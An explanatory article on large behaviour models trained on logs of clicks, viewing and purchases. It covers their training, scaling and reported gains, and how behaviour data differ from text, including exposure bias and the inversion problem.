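# Large behaviour models: AI trained on records of what people do, and the risk of steering them

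## What a large behaviour model is

A large behaviour model is a machine-learning model trained on records of what many people have done, such as clicks, viewing and purchases. It predicts what a particular person will do next. Over the past few years, banks, card networks, streaming services and advertising firms have built such models, and they use them to catch fraud, score credit, place adverts and pick recommendations. The predictions could also help with steering, which means choosing what to show or offer people to change what they do.

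Three features define the model. First, it learns from behaviour logs, which are time-ordered records of what users did on a service and sometimes of what the service showed them. Each entry in a log, called an event, is one action with its details, such as an item, a price and a time. Second, the model pools the logs of many people, so a prediction about one person draws on what others did after similar histories. Third, it outputs a probability for every action in a catalogue, the full set of items or actions it can predict. Given a history of events e₁ to eₙ, the model estimates P(eₙ₊₁ = a | e₁, …, eₙ) for each action a in the catalogue, and these probabilities add up to one.

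Suppose a shopping app holds this log for an invented customer, Dana:

| | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 21:04 | Search | "walking boots" |
| 2 | Mon 21:05 | View item | Boots A, £120, third in the results |
| 3 | Mon 21:09 | View item | Boots B, £85, seventh in the results |
| 4 | Wed 12:31 | View item | Boots B, £85, opened from a reminder email |
| 5 | Wed 12:33 | Add to basket | Boots B, £85 |
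| 6 | Wed 12:34 | View page | Delivery charges, £4.95 |

The model has to fill in the seventh row. It might give a probability of 0.34 to buying boots B, 0.29 to closing the app, 0.08 to going back to boots A and 0.06 to searching for a discount code, with the remaining 0.23 spread across everything else in the catalogue. These numbers come from all the other customers who put something in a basket and then looked at the delivery charges, because Dana's six events alone could never determine them.

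Row 4 records that Dana came back after the email, but not whether she would have come back without it. To measure the email's effect, the shop would need to run a randomised experiment, in which it sends the email to customers chosen at random and compares them with those who didn't get it.

*BehaveGPT* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a large behaviour model with a small catalogue of behaviours. The researchers used the phone logs of 81,102 Honor users from March to May 2024. Each logged event has a weekday, a time slot, a location and one of 114 event types, which the researchers sorted into 39 behaviours, such as news, work and entertainment. The model takes a sequence of recent events and gives the probability that each behaviour comes next. To predict further ahead, it adds its own prediction to the sequence as if it had happened and predicts again.

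People usually compare a large behaviour model with a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, which trains mainly on text to predict the next piece of text. A behaviour model also resembles a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Gong and colleagues distinguish these two by their aims. A recommender looks for the items most relevant to a user, typically to raise engagement (measured use of a service, such as clicks, watch time and return visits). A behaviour model forecasts what the user will do, whether or not that suits the service. The distinction holds in principle, but firms often build behaviour models to improve their recommenders. According to *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), a paper from the advertising company Teads, models pre-trained on user histories are already a standard part of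 industrial recommender systems.

### Other names, and other models with the same name

Models of this kind go by several names, and "large behaviour model" often refers to something else entirely. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, calls them "behavioral foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that a firm trains once and then adapts to many tasks. *LUMOS* (2025) uses "large user models" for much the same thing. Mastercard calls its version a "large tabular model" because it learns from structured tables of payments, as Flinter (2026) explains in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model*.

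The most prominent use of the term is in robotics. In September 2023 Toyota Research Institute announced a step towards "Large Behavior Models" for robots, named by analogy with LLMs, in *New Generative AI Technique Brings Researchers One Step Closer* (2023). These models take in camera images and other sensor readings and put out low-level movements. They learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating demonstrations, usually given by a human operator using remote control. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the institute's team trained several models on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and ran 1,800 real-world trials, with tasks such as coring an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor. Pretraining on many tasks reduced the number of demonstrations the robots needed to learn a new one. Boston Dynamics still uses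 the term for its Atlas humanoid's models, and it appears in the full title of *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026).

Such a model can set a breakfast tray but can't predict whether anyone will eat the breakfast. The shared name can cause confusion. Yokoi (2025), in an article for the business school IMD, moves from robots that load dishwashers to a "large behavior model" that predicts what customers will buy, as if one technology led to the other, but recordings of gripper movements contain no information about purchases.

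*Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more similar system from the company OMGene, also called the Large Behavioral Model. It predicts what individuals choose, but its input is a psychological profile. The study planned for 2,500 volunteers, who filled in questionnaires that scored them on 74 traits, such as extraversion and impulsivity. They also answered questions about some of 55 scenarios, such as a time when colleagues pressed them to break a rule. The team then fine-tuned an existing LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, to take a person's profile and a scenario and predict which option that person had picked.

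On scenarios held back from training, where guessing would score about 20%, the fine-tuned model was right 48% of the time when given only the five standard personality traits. The same LLM without the extra training scored 42%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 46%, too close to the fine-tuned model's 48% to tell them apart. With 20 traits, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose to 62%, and adding more traits barely changed it. Longer profiles barely improved Claude's accuracy.

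There are reasons to discount these figures. Some answers are much more common than others, and on a measure that corrects for this, the five-trait model scored 31%. The published example prompts also reveal part of the answer. One includes the participant's reply to a question about what information they "chose to conceal", then has the model predict whether they disclosed or concealed it. The test held out scenarios rather than people, so the same person could appear on both sides of the split. Because a long profile comes close to identifying a person, some of the gain from extra traits may come from the model memorising how that person tends to answer. Yellin and colleagues also note that the choices are partly recollected and partly hypothetical, and that people do not always act as they report. Behaviour logs avoid this problem because they record what people did, though they have other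 faults.

Centaur, another fine-tuned LLM, falls between the two. According to heise online's *Study: AI model "Centaur" predicts human behavior*, its training data contain more than 10 million decisions by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur comes close to meeting the definition because these are real choices pooled over many people, but they were made in laboratory tasks rather than in everyday activities such as shopping or watching television.

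Finally, a researcher can skip the behavioural training and prompt an LLM to play a person, such as a 43-year-old nurse with two children who worries about money. This method, called persona prompting, is attractive because it needs no logs. Yellin and colleagues list its known weaknesses, chiefly that the model drifts from its assigned character in long conversations and tends to overlook details in the middle of a long description. Economists are also testing how well LLMs predict people in general. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) does this for household economic behaviour. Some models are hybrids, such as the retail LLM in *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026), which learns from purchases written out as text.

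### Who holds the logs

Large behaviour models that fit the definition already exist inside single companies. Netflix trains on its own viewing records (*Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, 2026). The banking app Revolut trained the models in *PRAGMA* (2026) on its customers' transactions, their movements around the app and the messages they received. The training data covered 24 billion events from 26 million user records in over 100 countries, according to NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models*. Visa trained its model, summarised in *CADENCE* (2026), on six billion card transactions to predict the details of each cardholder's next one. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, trained on tens of billions of transactions. Mastercard has used billions so far and plans to use hundreds of billions,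 according to Flinter.

Some of these models fit the definition only loosely. Revolut's and Teads's models learn by filling in hidden parts of a history, and they need further training before they predict a specific outcome, such as a click or a missed loan payment.

A payment company records its customers' payments across thousands of shops, but not what else they do. Alipay, the Chinese payment app, records more because people also use other services inside it. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) describes training on the bills, in-app activity and mini-program use of between 100 million and 2 billion users, over 30 to 270 days. The median user still generates only about six events a day. Wearable devices record different behaviour, and *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) used 2.5 billion hours of this data from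 162,000 people to predict health.

Other firms combine records from many companies. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* describes a model of browsing across many publishers' sites, which helps Teads decide how to bid in auctions for advertising space. Tasbin (2026), in *Introducing ATHENA*, presents a model trained across 603 separate businesses as an answer to the "walled gardens" of Google, Meta and Amazon, each of which records people only as users of its own services. To make the businesses' logs comparable, the model's event data is translated into a shared vocabulary of 90 event types, which covers actions as different as saving an article and putting a shirt in a basket. Forrester's *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat* describes a similar division in finance, where Revolut trains on its own data while the credit-scoring company FICO sells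 a model trained on data from across the industry.

Advertising companies make the boldest claims. Yobi's *The first Behavioral Foundation Model* lists purchases, searches, television viewing and physical movement among the model's data, obtained through exclusive partnerships. GroundTruth (2026) calls its system a Large Behavioral Model, "trained to predict future human behavior rather than the next word". The system draws on more than 15,000 signals from 7 million places in the United States and scores over 2 billion mobile advertising IDs for what their owners are likely to buy or visit. Each ID belongs to a device, so the number of people is smaller. These claims are the companies' own marketing and deserve caution, but the companies are clearly moving towards models trained on many kinds of behaviour.

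No known model covers most of a person's life. One obstacle is commercial. NVIDIA sells transaction models to banks by arguing that a bank's data are a history its competitors cannot copy, which is also a reason for the bank not to share them. Much of what people do, such as talking to a neighbour or deciding against a purchase, may also never be recorded.

### The wider ambition

The clearest statement of a broader model's purpose is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Foundation Models*, which describes a project that aims to compress huge amounts of individual economic behaviour into one model. The data are clickstreams, which record the sequence of pages people visit and what they click, perhaps with screenshots of the pages. During training, the model has to fill in hidden actions or screens in each user's history.

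The result is a policy, written π(action | screen, θᵢ). A policy is a function that turns a situation into an action or into probabilities for several actions. Here, the situation is the screen in front of the user. The other input, θᵢ, is a set of numbers that represents whatever makes user i act differently from others facing the same screen. Commercial systems use something similar. Yobi, for example, reduces each consumer to a single vector of numbers chosen to help predict purchases and other actions.

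Averaging π over the whole population of θ values turns a model of individuals into a model of a market. In an invented example, 70% of shoppers are careful with money and buy a £100 coat with probability 0.10, while the other 30% buy it with probability 0.30. Sales per visitor are 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. If the price rises to £110 and the two probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.28, sales per visitor drop to 0.112. That is a 30% fall for a 10% price rise, and seven-eighths of it comes from the careful shoppers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants such estimates for market shares, for the response of demand to price, and for products that have not yet been launched. The estimates would be right only if the model had learned how a price change affects people, and not just what else tended to happen when prices were high.

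Stanford's π describes the customer, but in recommender systems "policy" usually means the service's rule for choosing what to show or offer, given what it knows about the user. Services often train such a rule by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, such as one point per sale, and shifts towards actions that bring a high total. According to NVIDIA, the payment company Adyen already uses reinforcement learning to raise its merchants' completed sales while holding down risk. With a good enough model of the customer, a service could do much of this trial and error on simulated copies of Dana before emailing the real Dana.

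## How a model is fitted to clicks, viewing and purchases

A new behaviour model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the model's first predictions about Dana are guesses. Training software gives the model logged histories, measures how much probability it assigned to what each person did next, and adjusts the parameters so that it would have assigned that action a little more. Engineers call this next-event prediction.

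### From a log entry to a probability

Brüel Gabrielsson, of Unbox AI, describes the usual design, which has two parts. One part, the embedder, turns the details of a single event into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Row 3 of Dana's log would go in as text (the name of boots B), categories (a view, on a phone), numbers (£85, Monday 21:09) and possibly a photo. Because the embedder uses these details rather than a serial number, it can produce a vector for a boot that went on sale this morning.

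A transformer, the kind of network inside LLMs, then processes the vectors in order. Each layer updates an event's vector by mixing in information from earlier events, giving more weight to those that matter more for the prediction. When Dana looks at the delivery charges, the boots in the basket probably get a lot of weight and Monday's search much less. The final vector for the last event, h, summarises the history. Because no event's vector includes information from later events, a single history provides many predictions for training, one after each event. Brüel Gabrielsson used histories of 256 events.

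The model then compares h with the vector of every action in the catalogue. It does this with a dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, that Dana's history gives h = (2, 1), and that the catalogue has only three actions:

| Action | Vector | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
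| Buy boots B | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Close the app | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Go back to boots A | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The last two columns show the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total, here 11.11. If zⱼ is the score of action j, the probability of that action is pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), where the sum runs over the whole catalogue.

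Suppose Dana closes the app. The cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model did, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action Dana took. That probability was about 0.24, so the loss is about 1.41. If Dana had bought the boots, the loss would have been about 0.41.

The predicted probabilities also determine the size of each correction. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the action's predicted probability, with one subtracted if that action happened. The slopes are +0.67 for buying, −0.76 for closing the app and +0.09 for going back to boots A. Training moves scores against the slope, so it raises the score for closing the app and lowers the other two, with the larger drop for buying. It can only do this by changing the parameters of the embedder and the transformer, which every prediction shares, so Dana's visit also shifts the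 predictions for other people with similar histories.

Over many histories, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each action follows. If 34 in every 100 customers in Dana's position buy, the best prediction is a 0.34 probability of buying.

### Training on a sample of the catalogue

The sum in the softmax takes too much computation when the catalogue is large. The catalogue in Brüel Gabrielsson's study holds about 100 million actions, and training runs through about a billion events. Scoring every action at every event would take about 10¹⁷ dot products. With vectors of a thousand numbers, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, twenty times the largest training budget in the study. The embedder would also have to recompute all 100 million vectors whenever its parameters changed.

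During training, the model therefore has to pick out the real next action from a shortlist that also includes a sample of other actions, called negatives. The negatives that need the least extra computation are the next actions of other people in the same batch (the group of histories the model processes together), because the embedder has already computed their vectors. A batch of 64 histories of 256 events supplies up to 16,384 candidates.

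This shortcut distorts what the model learns about popularity. Popular actions are often somebody else's next action, so they are often drawn as negatives, and training repeatedly pushes their scores down. If q(y) is the chance of drawing action y as a negative, and p(y | h) is the true probability of y after history h, uncorrected training moves the model towards p(y | h) / q(y).

Suppose closing the app makes up 10% of all events and searching for a discount code makes up 0.1%. After Dana's history, the true probabilities are 0.29 and 0.06. Dividing each probability by the action's overall frequency gives 2.9 for closing the app and 60 for the discount code. The model would rank the discount code far ahead, although Dana is nearly five times as likely to close the app, because its scores measure how much more likely each action is for Dana than for users overall.

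Subtracting ln q(y) from each score during training can cancel the distortion. Brüel Gabrielsson instead trains the model in two stages. The embedder and transformer first train together on negatives from the batch. The embedder then stays fixed, so the system can store a vector for every action, and the transformer continues training with up to 2 million extra negatives. These are drawn from the whole catalogue with equal probability, so popular actions no longer get extra pushes. Using more of these negatives brings the model closer to the true probabilities.

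### HSTU, and items spelled out in codes

Industrial recommender systems reached this design by a different route. For about a decade they worked as a chain of separate models, according to *TGR* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Early models picked out candidates and later ones ranked them. Each item had its own entry in a huge table of vectors. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that in YouTube's leading model of this kind, the neural network made up only 0.4% of the parameters, and nearly all the rest were in tables.

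Most such models failed to improve when firms gave them more computing power, according to Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Their team at Meta proposed a new architecture, HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units), and treated recommendation as continuing a sequence. NVIDIA explains that HSTU arranges each user's history by time, alternating items and actions, such as a video, a like, another video, a skip. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains how this format combines two older tasks. The model finds candidates by predicting the next item, and ranks them by predicting the action that follows a given item. *TGR* reports that HSTU achieved a 12.4% gain in live tests at Meta, but doesn't name the measure.

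Another approach is to generate the next item instead of scoring the whole catalogue. The TIGER framework gave each item a short code and trained a model to generate the next item's code one piece at a time, much as an LLM generates a word from fragments. Google's PLUM builds on TIGER for YouTube's billions of videos.

To make a code, PLUM turns a video's content, such as its images, sound and text, into a vector. It finds the closest match in a codebook of 2,048 standard vectors and records that entry's number. It then subtracts the match from the video's vector, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second codebook of 1,024 entries, and repeats with smaller and smaller codebooks. With three codebooks, a video's code might be (412, 87, 9). The three codebooks hold 3,584 entries in total but can form over a billion codes. Similar videos tend to share their opening numbers, and the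 system is also trained to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together.

The probability of a video is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the model gives 412 a probability of 0.5, 87 a probability of 0.4 after 412, and 9 a probability of 0.6 after both, the video's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Each step has few enough options for a full softmax, so training needs no sampled negatives and avoids the distortion they cause.

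A model can generate a code that belongs to no video, which happened less than 5% of the time in PLUM, and a few videos share a code. An early mistake in a code also leads the model to the wrong part of the catalogue. *TGR* measured this with a TIGER model on Amazon beauty products. The model got the third number right 77% of the time when the earlier numbers were right, but only 0.6% of the time when they were wrong. The low figure is close to inevitable, because the third number's meaning depends on the numbers before it. The bigger problem was the first number, where the model's top choice was wrong 92% of the time. Systems limit the effect of early mistakes with beam search, which keeps several promising partial codes until the end.

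PLUM also starts from an existing LLM, Google's Gemini. Its makers trained Gemini further on about 260 billion tokens (words, word fragments and codes), taking half the examples from watch histories and half from descriptions of videos. Then they trained it to generate the codes of videos that people had clicked. To see what each stage contributed, they tested how often the video a person really watched next was among the model's top ten:

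| Starting point | Without the further training | With the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 19% | 27% |
| Gemini | 23% | 28% |

Most of the improvement came from the further training on YouTube's own data. Starting from an LLM added one percentage point for models that had this training.

In the last stage of training PLUM, He and colleagues choose clicks according to a hand-made score based on engagement and satisfaction. The model therefore learns to predict the clicks that YouTube values, which is a step from forecasting towards recommending. Some services go further by applying reinforcement learning.

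### How large to make the model

A firm with a fixed computing budget has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more data. Brüel Gabrielsson studied this in June 2026 by training about 600 models on shoppers' searches, views, clicks and purchases, with budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations.

The embedder should have about 2% of the model's parameters, whatever the budget. The loss barely changed between 2% and 6%, and rose beyond that. Each embedder parameter requires about 24 times as much computation per event as a transformer parameter. A large embedder also tends to memorise popular items, because it processes them hundreds or thousands of times.

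The balance between parameters and data did change with the budget:

| Training budget (operations) | Best number of parameters | Events for training | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.7 million | 240 million | 344 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.7 million | 1.9 billion | 222 |
| 10¹⁹ | 216 million | 7.7 billion | 36 |

The rule of thumb for LLMs is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Small behaviour models need far more data per parameter, but the gap narrows as computing power increases. With ten times the computing power, a firm should make the model about four times as large and train it on 2.4 times as many events.

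These figures come from smooth curves fitted to the results, and the individual runs were less regular. The best run at each budget had 157 events per parameter at the smallest budget, 49 at 10¹⁷, 135 at 10¹⁸ and 15 at 10¹⁹. The downward trend is believable, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Gong and colleagues reached a very different answer for BehaveGPT, the model of phone use. They estimated that about five events per parameter were enough, and concluded that behaviour models don't need extremely large datasets. But they tried only between one and ten events per parameter, so their experiment couldn't have found an optimum in the hundreds. Their model also has only 39 behaviours to learn, which is much easier than learning a catalogue of 100 million actions.

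Brüel Gabrielsson found that the best recipe depends on how a firm measures success. Success can be measured by the loss or by recall@10, the share of cases in which the real next action is among the model's top ten predictions. At 10¹⁷ operations, the run with the lowest loss used a million extra negatives, while the run with the best recall@10 used 65,000. At the smallest budget, adjusting the number of negatives to lower the loss usually made recall worse. By 10¹⁸ operations, the settings with lower loss also had better recall. Brüel Gabrielsson advises choosing the measure that matters in use before tuning anything else.

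The study covers one design and one retailer's kind of data, and its computing budgets are small. PLUM's further training alone used 10²² operations, a thousand times the study's largest budget. Larger systems seem to keep improving. Meta found that the accuracy of its advertising models rises by roughly the same amount each time it multiplies computing power by a given factor, with no sign yet of levelling off, and Netflix has reported gains from larger models. PLUM performed best with 900 million active parameters (the ones in use at each step). Its 3-billion version did no better, but had been trained on little more than half the data when training stopped.

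### Gains in live tests

The most convincing evidence that these models work comes from A/B tests, randomised experiments that compare a new system with the old one. YouTube and Tencent describe such tests. Meta reports gains from its live services but doesn't say how it measured them.

Meta launched GEM, its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, in the first half of 2025. GEM learns from histories of people's responses to adverts and their other activity on Meta's apps, which can contain thousands of events. Meta mostly uses GEM to transfer what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which choose the adverts. By August 2026, GEM had trillions of parameters in its tables and billions in its neural network, and Meta was training it on several thousand of the latest graphics chips. Over a year, the company had quadrupled the computing power it used to train GEM.

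A related system, the Adaptive Ranking Model, handles live requests itself. It has about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Meta achieved this speed partly by processing each person's history once per request and reusing the result for every candidate advert.

Tencent's report covers several models. CCFormer ranks candidates, as HSTU does, but condenses long histories to save computing power. BARGE generates item codes and adds safeguards against early errors. Tencent tested CCFormer in five services for two weeks, with more than a million users a day in each test group, and found statistically significant gains in all five. It has since launched CCFormer fully in two of them and uses BARGE as one of its sources of candidates.

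| System | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| PLUM, YouTube Shorts | More candidates from the best older model | Click-through +4.96%, engaged users +0.28%, satisfaction +0.39% |
| PLUM, longer YouTube videos | More candidates from the best older model | Click-through +0.76%, engaged users +0.07%, satisfaction +0.06% |
| GEM | Not stated | Ad conversions +5% on Instagram, +3% on Facebook Feed |
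| Adaptive Ranking Model, Instagram | Not stated | Ad conversions +3%, click-through +5%, for targeted users |
| CCFormer, Tencent video service | Long-established ranking model | Click-through +3.57%, watch time +1.29% |
| CCFormer, Tencent adverts | HSTU | Advertising revenue +1.71% |
| BARGE, Tencent media service | Existing multi-stage system | Click-through +0.60%, reading time +1.70% |

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants someone to take, such as making a purchase or signing up. GEM's figures are for the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026 Meta reported cumulative increases in conversions of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, but credited them to its sequence models "together with our broader modeling innovations". These increases may overlap with the earlier gains, so the two sets of figures can't simply be added together.

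Most of these changes are small in percentage terms, though a 1.71% rise in advertising revenue is a lot of money for a company of Tencent's size. Because the A/B tests changed what randomly chosen people saw, they show that the new models caused those people to click, watch or read more, and didn't just forecast their behaviour.

The service's choice of measure matters here too. When He and colleagues compared the recommendations directly, they found that among longer videos, people clicked on PLUM's recommendations 42% more often than on the older model's, but watched each video for 28% less time. They also watched a larger fraction of each video, which suggests that PLUM was recommending shorter ones. PLUM also recommended a wider range of videos. On Shorts, 95% of what it showed was spread across 13 times as many different videos as with the older model.

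### Gains on stored data

Other results come only from offline tests, in which researchers hide part of a log and check whether the model can predict it. Gains in these tests tend to look bigger than gains with live users. On stored data, BARGE put the right item in its top five 10% to 17% more often than a rival code-based model, but its live gain in click-through was 0.60%. An offline figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect on users, although these two figures don't show exactly how much a gain shrinks in practice, because they use different measures and compare BARGE with different systems.

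Nubank and Featurespace train their models to predict the next transaction, as Visa does, according to *CADENCE*. Revolut's model, described in *PRAGMA*, instead learns to fill in gaps in a customer's records. Some gaps are single values, such as an amount, and others are whole events or every value of one type. Filling gaps lets the model use what happened after a gap as well as before it, which suits a bank that wants a good summary of a customer. Revolut then adapts the model to each task by training extra parameters, which make up 2% to 4% of the total.

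The largest version, with a billion parameters, beat Revolut's existing credit-scoring model by 130% on a measure of how well a model picks out the few customers who will default. Revolut does not disclose the underlying scores, so the 130% gain could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.115 or from 0.30 to 0.69. The gain was 12% on a more common measure of ranking. It was about 6% for spotting payments that will recur next month, a task on which a model a hundred times smaller did nearly as well.

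Most of the improvement came from using a network that could process a person's raw history, and the rest came from pretraining it on 24 billion events from other people's histories. Revolut also trained the 100-million-parameter version from scratch on the credit data alone. The pretrained version beat the bank's old model by 98% but beat the one trained from scratch by only 13%, so the model without pretraining must already have been about 75% better than the old one.

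Gong and colleagues also tested BehaveGPT only on stored logs. Its catalogue is small enough for a full softmax, but a few behaviours dominate the data, and ordinary training would neglect the rest. The team therefore trained the model to perform well under the most damaging shift in the mix of behaviours, and allowed larger shifts for rare ones. With all 39 behaviours counted equally, BehaveGPT recognised 52% of cases, against 47% for the best of ten rivals. The scale of the data is unclear, because the paper gives the size of the Honor data as 2 million events in one place and 206 million in another, and the total for training as 600 million.

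The team also tried starting from an LLM's parameters instead of random ones. The version that started from the LLM had the lower loss with about 50 million records, but the model trained only on behaviour did better with 600 million.

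## How learning from actions differs from learning from text

Large behaviour models and LLMs often share a network design and a training method, since both learn to predict what comes next in a sequence. They differ mainly in what the sequence contains. People write sentences on purpose, usually so that someone else will understand them. Dana, by contrast, left a log without setting out to write one, because the shop recorded Dana's taps on screens it had arranged.

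### Words and products

An LLM works with a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 words and word fragments. Zhai and colleagues put the vocabulary of a large recommender system at billions of entries, and it changes all the time. The word "boots" appears in millions of documents and means much the same today as it did last year. The product Boots B may be sold for only one season, and it has no clicks when it first goes on sale.

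A model that knows each product only by an arbitrary serial number can't judge who might want boots B until people start clicking on them. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) says that many recommenders generalise poorly to new and rarely chosen items. Embedders and item codes ease the problem, but *Efficient Item ID Generation for Large-Scale LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) explains that codes are slow to generate because an LLM needs another full pass through its network for each piece of a code. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compact language model that aims to learn patterns that still hold when the catalogue changes, such as what people tend to want after a given purchase.

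Descriptions leave a lot out, though. An LLM that has read every web page about walking boots might guess that their buyers also want thick socks, but it would struggle to guess which of two similar brands Dana's fellow customers buy next, because hardly anyone writes that down. *RecBase* (2025) calls this a knowledge gap, meaning that LLMs have trouble with how items relate to one another in people's histories. The paper's two models, with 0.3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, learned from sequences of items in many fields. Without further training, they did better on new recommendation tasks than rivals built on language models.

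### Private records without reasons

LLM developers can collect much of their training text from the public web. Common Crawl, a project that archives web pages, gathers more than 20 terabytes of text a month. Records of what people did after reading the text are much harder to get. *Large Content and Behavior Models* (Khandelwal, Agrawal et al., 2024) gives the example of the Enron emails, about 600,000 messages from the energy company. An LLM can learn from them how people write emails, but the collection doesn't show whether anyone opened a message or how long they spent reading it. Developers also tend to remove likes, shares and reply counts when they prepare forum posts for training.

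The companies that run services hold nearly all the large behaviour logs. Academic researchers may have to rely on data from a few thousand volunteers. Outsiders usually can't retrain a company's model or check its claims on the same data.

Even complete logs don't record why people did what they did. If Dana closes the app after looking at the delivery charges, £4.95 may have been too much, or Dana's train may have arrived. The log would be the same either way. If Dana had posted a complaint about the charge, an LLM could learn the connection between the charge and Dana's leaving from one sentence. A behaviour model has to infer it from how often many customers leave after seeing different charges, and even then it learns a pattern without an explanation.

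Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, had a set of Amazon shopping sessions that lacked the shoppers' reasons, so they used an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to invent them. They gave Claude each page, what the shopper did next, and examples from real shoppers who had thought aloud. For a click on the "4 stars and up" filter, Claude might write that the shopper wanted comfortable clothes with high ratings. These explanations improved predictions, but Claude wrote them after the fact, and the researchers did not intend them to reproduce anyone's real thoughts.

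The reasons people write down themselves aren't fully reliable either. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that people often know which of two options they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. From text, an LLM can learn the reasons people give, which may differ from the causes of what they do.

### Mistaking exposure for taste

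Customers can't click on boots that a shop never displays. A log of their clicks therefore contains only choices among the options the shop selected, and a model trained on it can reproduce the shop's selection as if it were the customers' taste. Researchers call this exposure bias.

Suppose the shop shows each of 1,000 customers one of two pairs of boots, which it picks at random but with A much more likely:

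| | Customers who saw them | Purchases | Share of all purchases | Purchases per customer who saw them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots A | 900 | 90 | 82% | 10% |
| Boots B | 100 | 20 | 18% | 20% |

A model trained only on the purchases will predict that a buyer is more than four times as likely to choose A as B. This forecast is correct as long as the shop keeps displaying the boots the same way. But it is backwards as a measure of taste, because people who see B are twice as likely to buy it as people who see A are to buy A.

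The mistake gets worse if the shop acts on the forecast. If it now shows A to all 1,000 customers, it will sell about 100 pairs of A and none of B. It would have sold about 200 pairs if it had shown everyone B instead. A model trained on the new log will have no evidence that anybody wants B.

Dividing purchases by the number of people who saw each item corrects the error here only if the shop recorded what it displayed and chose the viewers at random. If it showed B only to keen walkers, the 20% might reflect who saw the boots more than how appealing they were. No correction can show how appealing an item is if nobody saw it.

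One way to reduce the problem is to train a model on how people react to what they see. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes a music service's system that learns to predict both the next item and the user's feedback. The feedback task is closer to the table's last column because the model is given the item and predicts what the listener did with it, though the task still covers only music that reached a listener.

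The order of the options also affects what people choose. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes how eye-tracking studies measured "position bias" in web searches, where people are more likely to click on a result near the top even when a lower one answers their question better. Search engines improved once their rankings allowed for this. In Dana's log, boots A were third in the results and boots B were seventh, so the click on B may be the stronger sign of interest. A model can learn this only if the log records each result's position.

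Other parts of a situation can mislead a model in the same way. Morewedge and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns about retirement saving. In a workplace that automatically takes savings from future pay rises, people save more, and the algorithm would infer that they like saving. In a workplace where savings reduce today's pay, people save less, and it would infer the opposite, even though the two groups may be very similar.

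Writers face fewer constraints of this kind because they don't have to choose their sentences from a short list. They can mention boots that no shop displayed. What they write about still depends on what they have seen, so an LLM also learns from a skewed sample of the world.

### The inversion problem

Even a record of everything Dana saw wouldn't show what a click meant. Kleinberg et al. illustrate this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always disappear, so it orders bigger bags, then more of them. Its predictions are accurate, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

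Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state, such as what someone wants on reflection, but the data record only behaviour, so a designer has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. Kleinberg et al. compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew needs physics to work out a distance from the time a sound takes to return. A designer similarly needs psychology to infer a preference from a click.

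More click data doesn't help distinguish considered choices from impulsive ones. Suppose that 30% of the people who see each of two videos click on it. For the first video, 25 percentage points come from people who would still choose it after some thought, and 5 come from impulse. For the second, those numbers are reversed. Another million views would give a more precise estimate of the 30%, but the clicks would still look the same for both videos.

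A company has an inversion problem if it wants satisfied users and treats clicks as evidence of satisfaction, but not if it only wants clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a mathematical model of a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. In the model, people can spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. Changes to the platform can also raise engagement steadily until people suddenly quit. Whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes to increase it.

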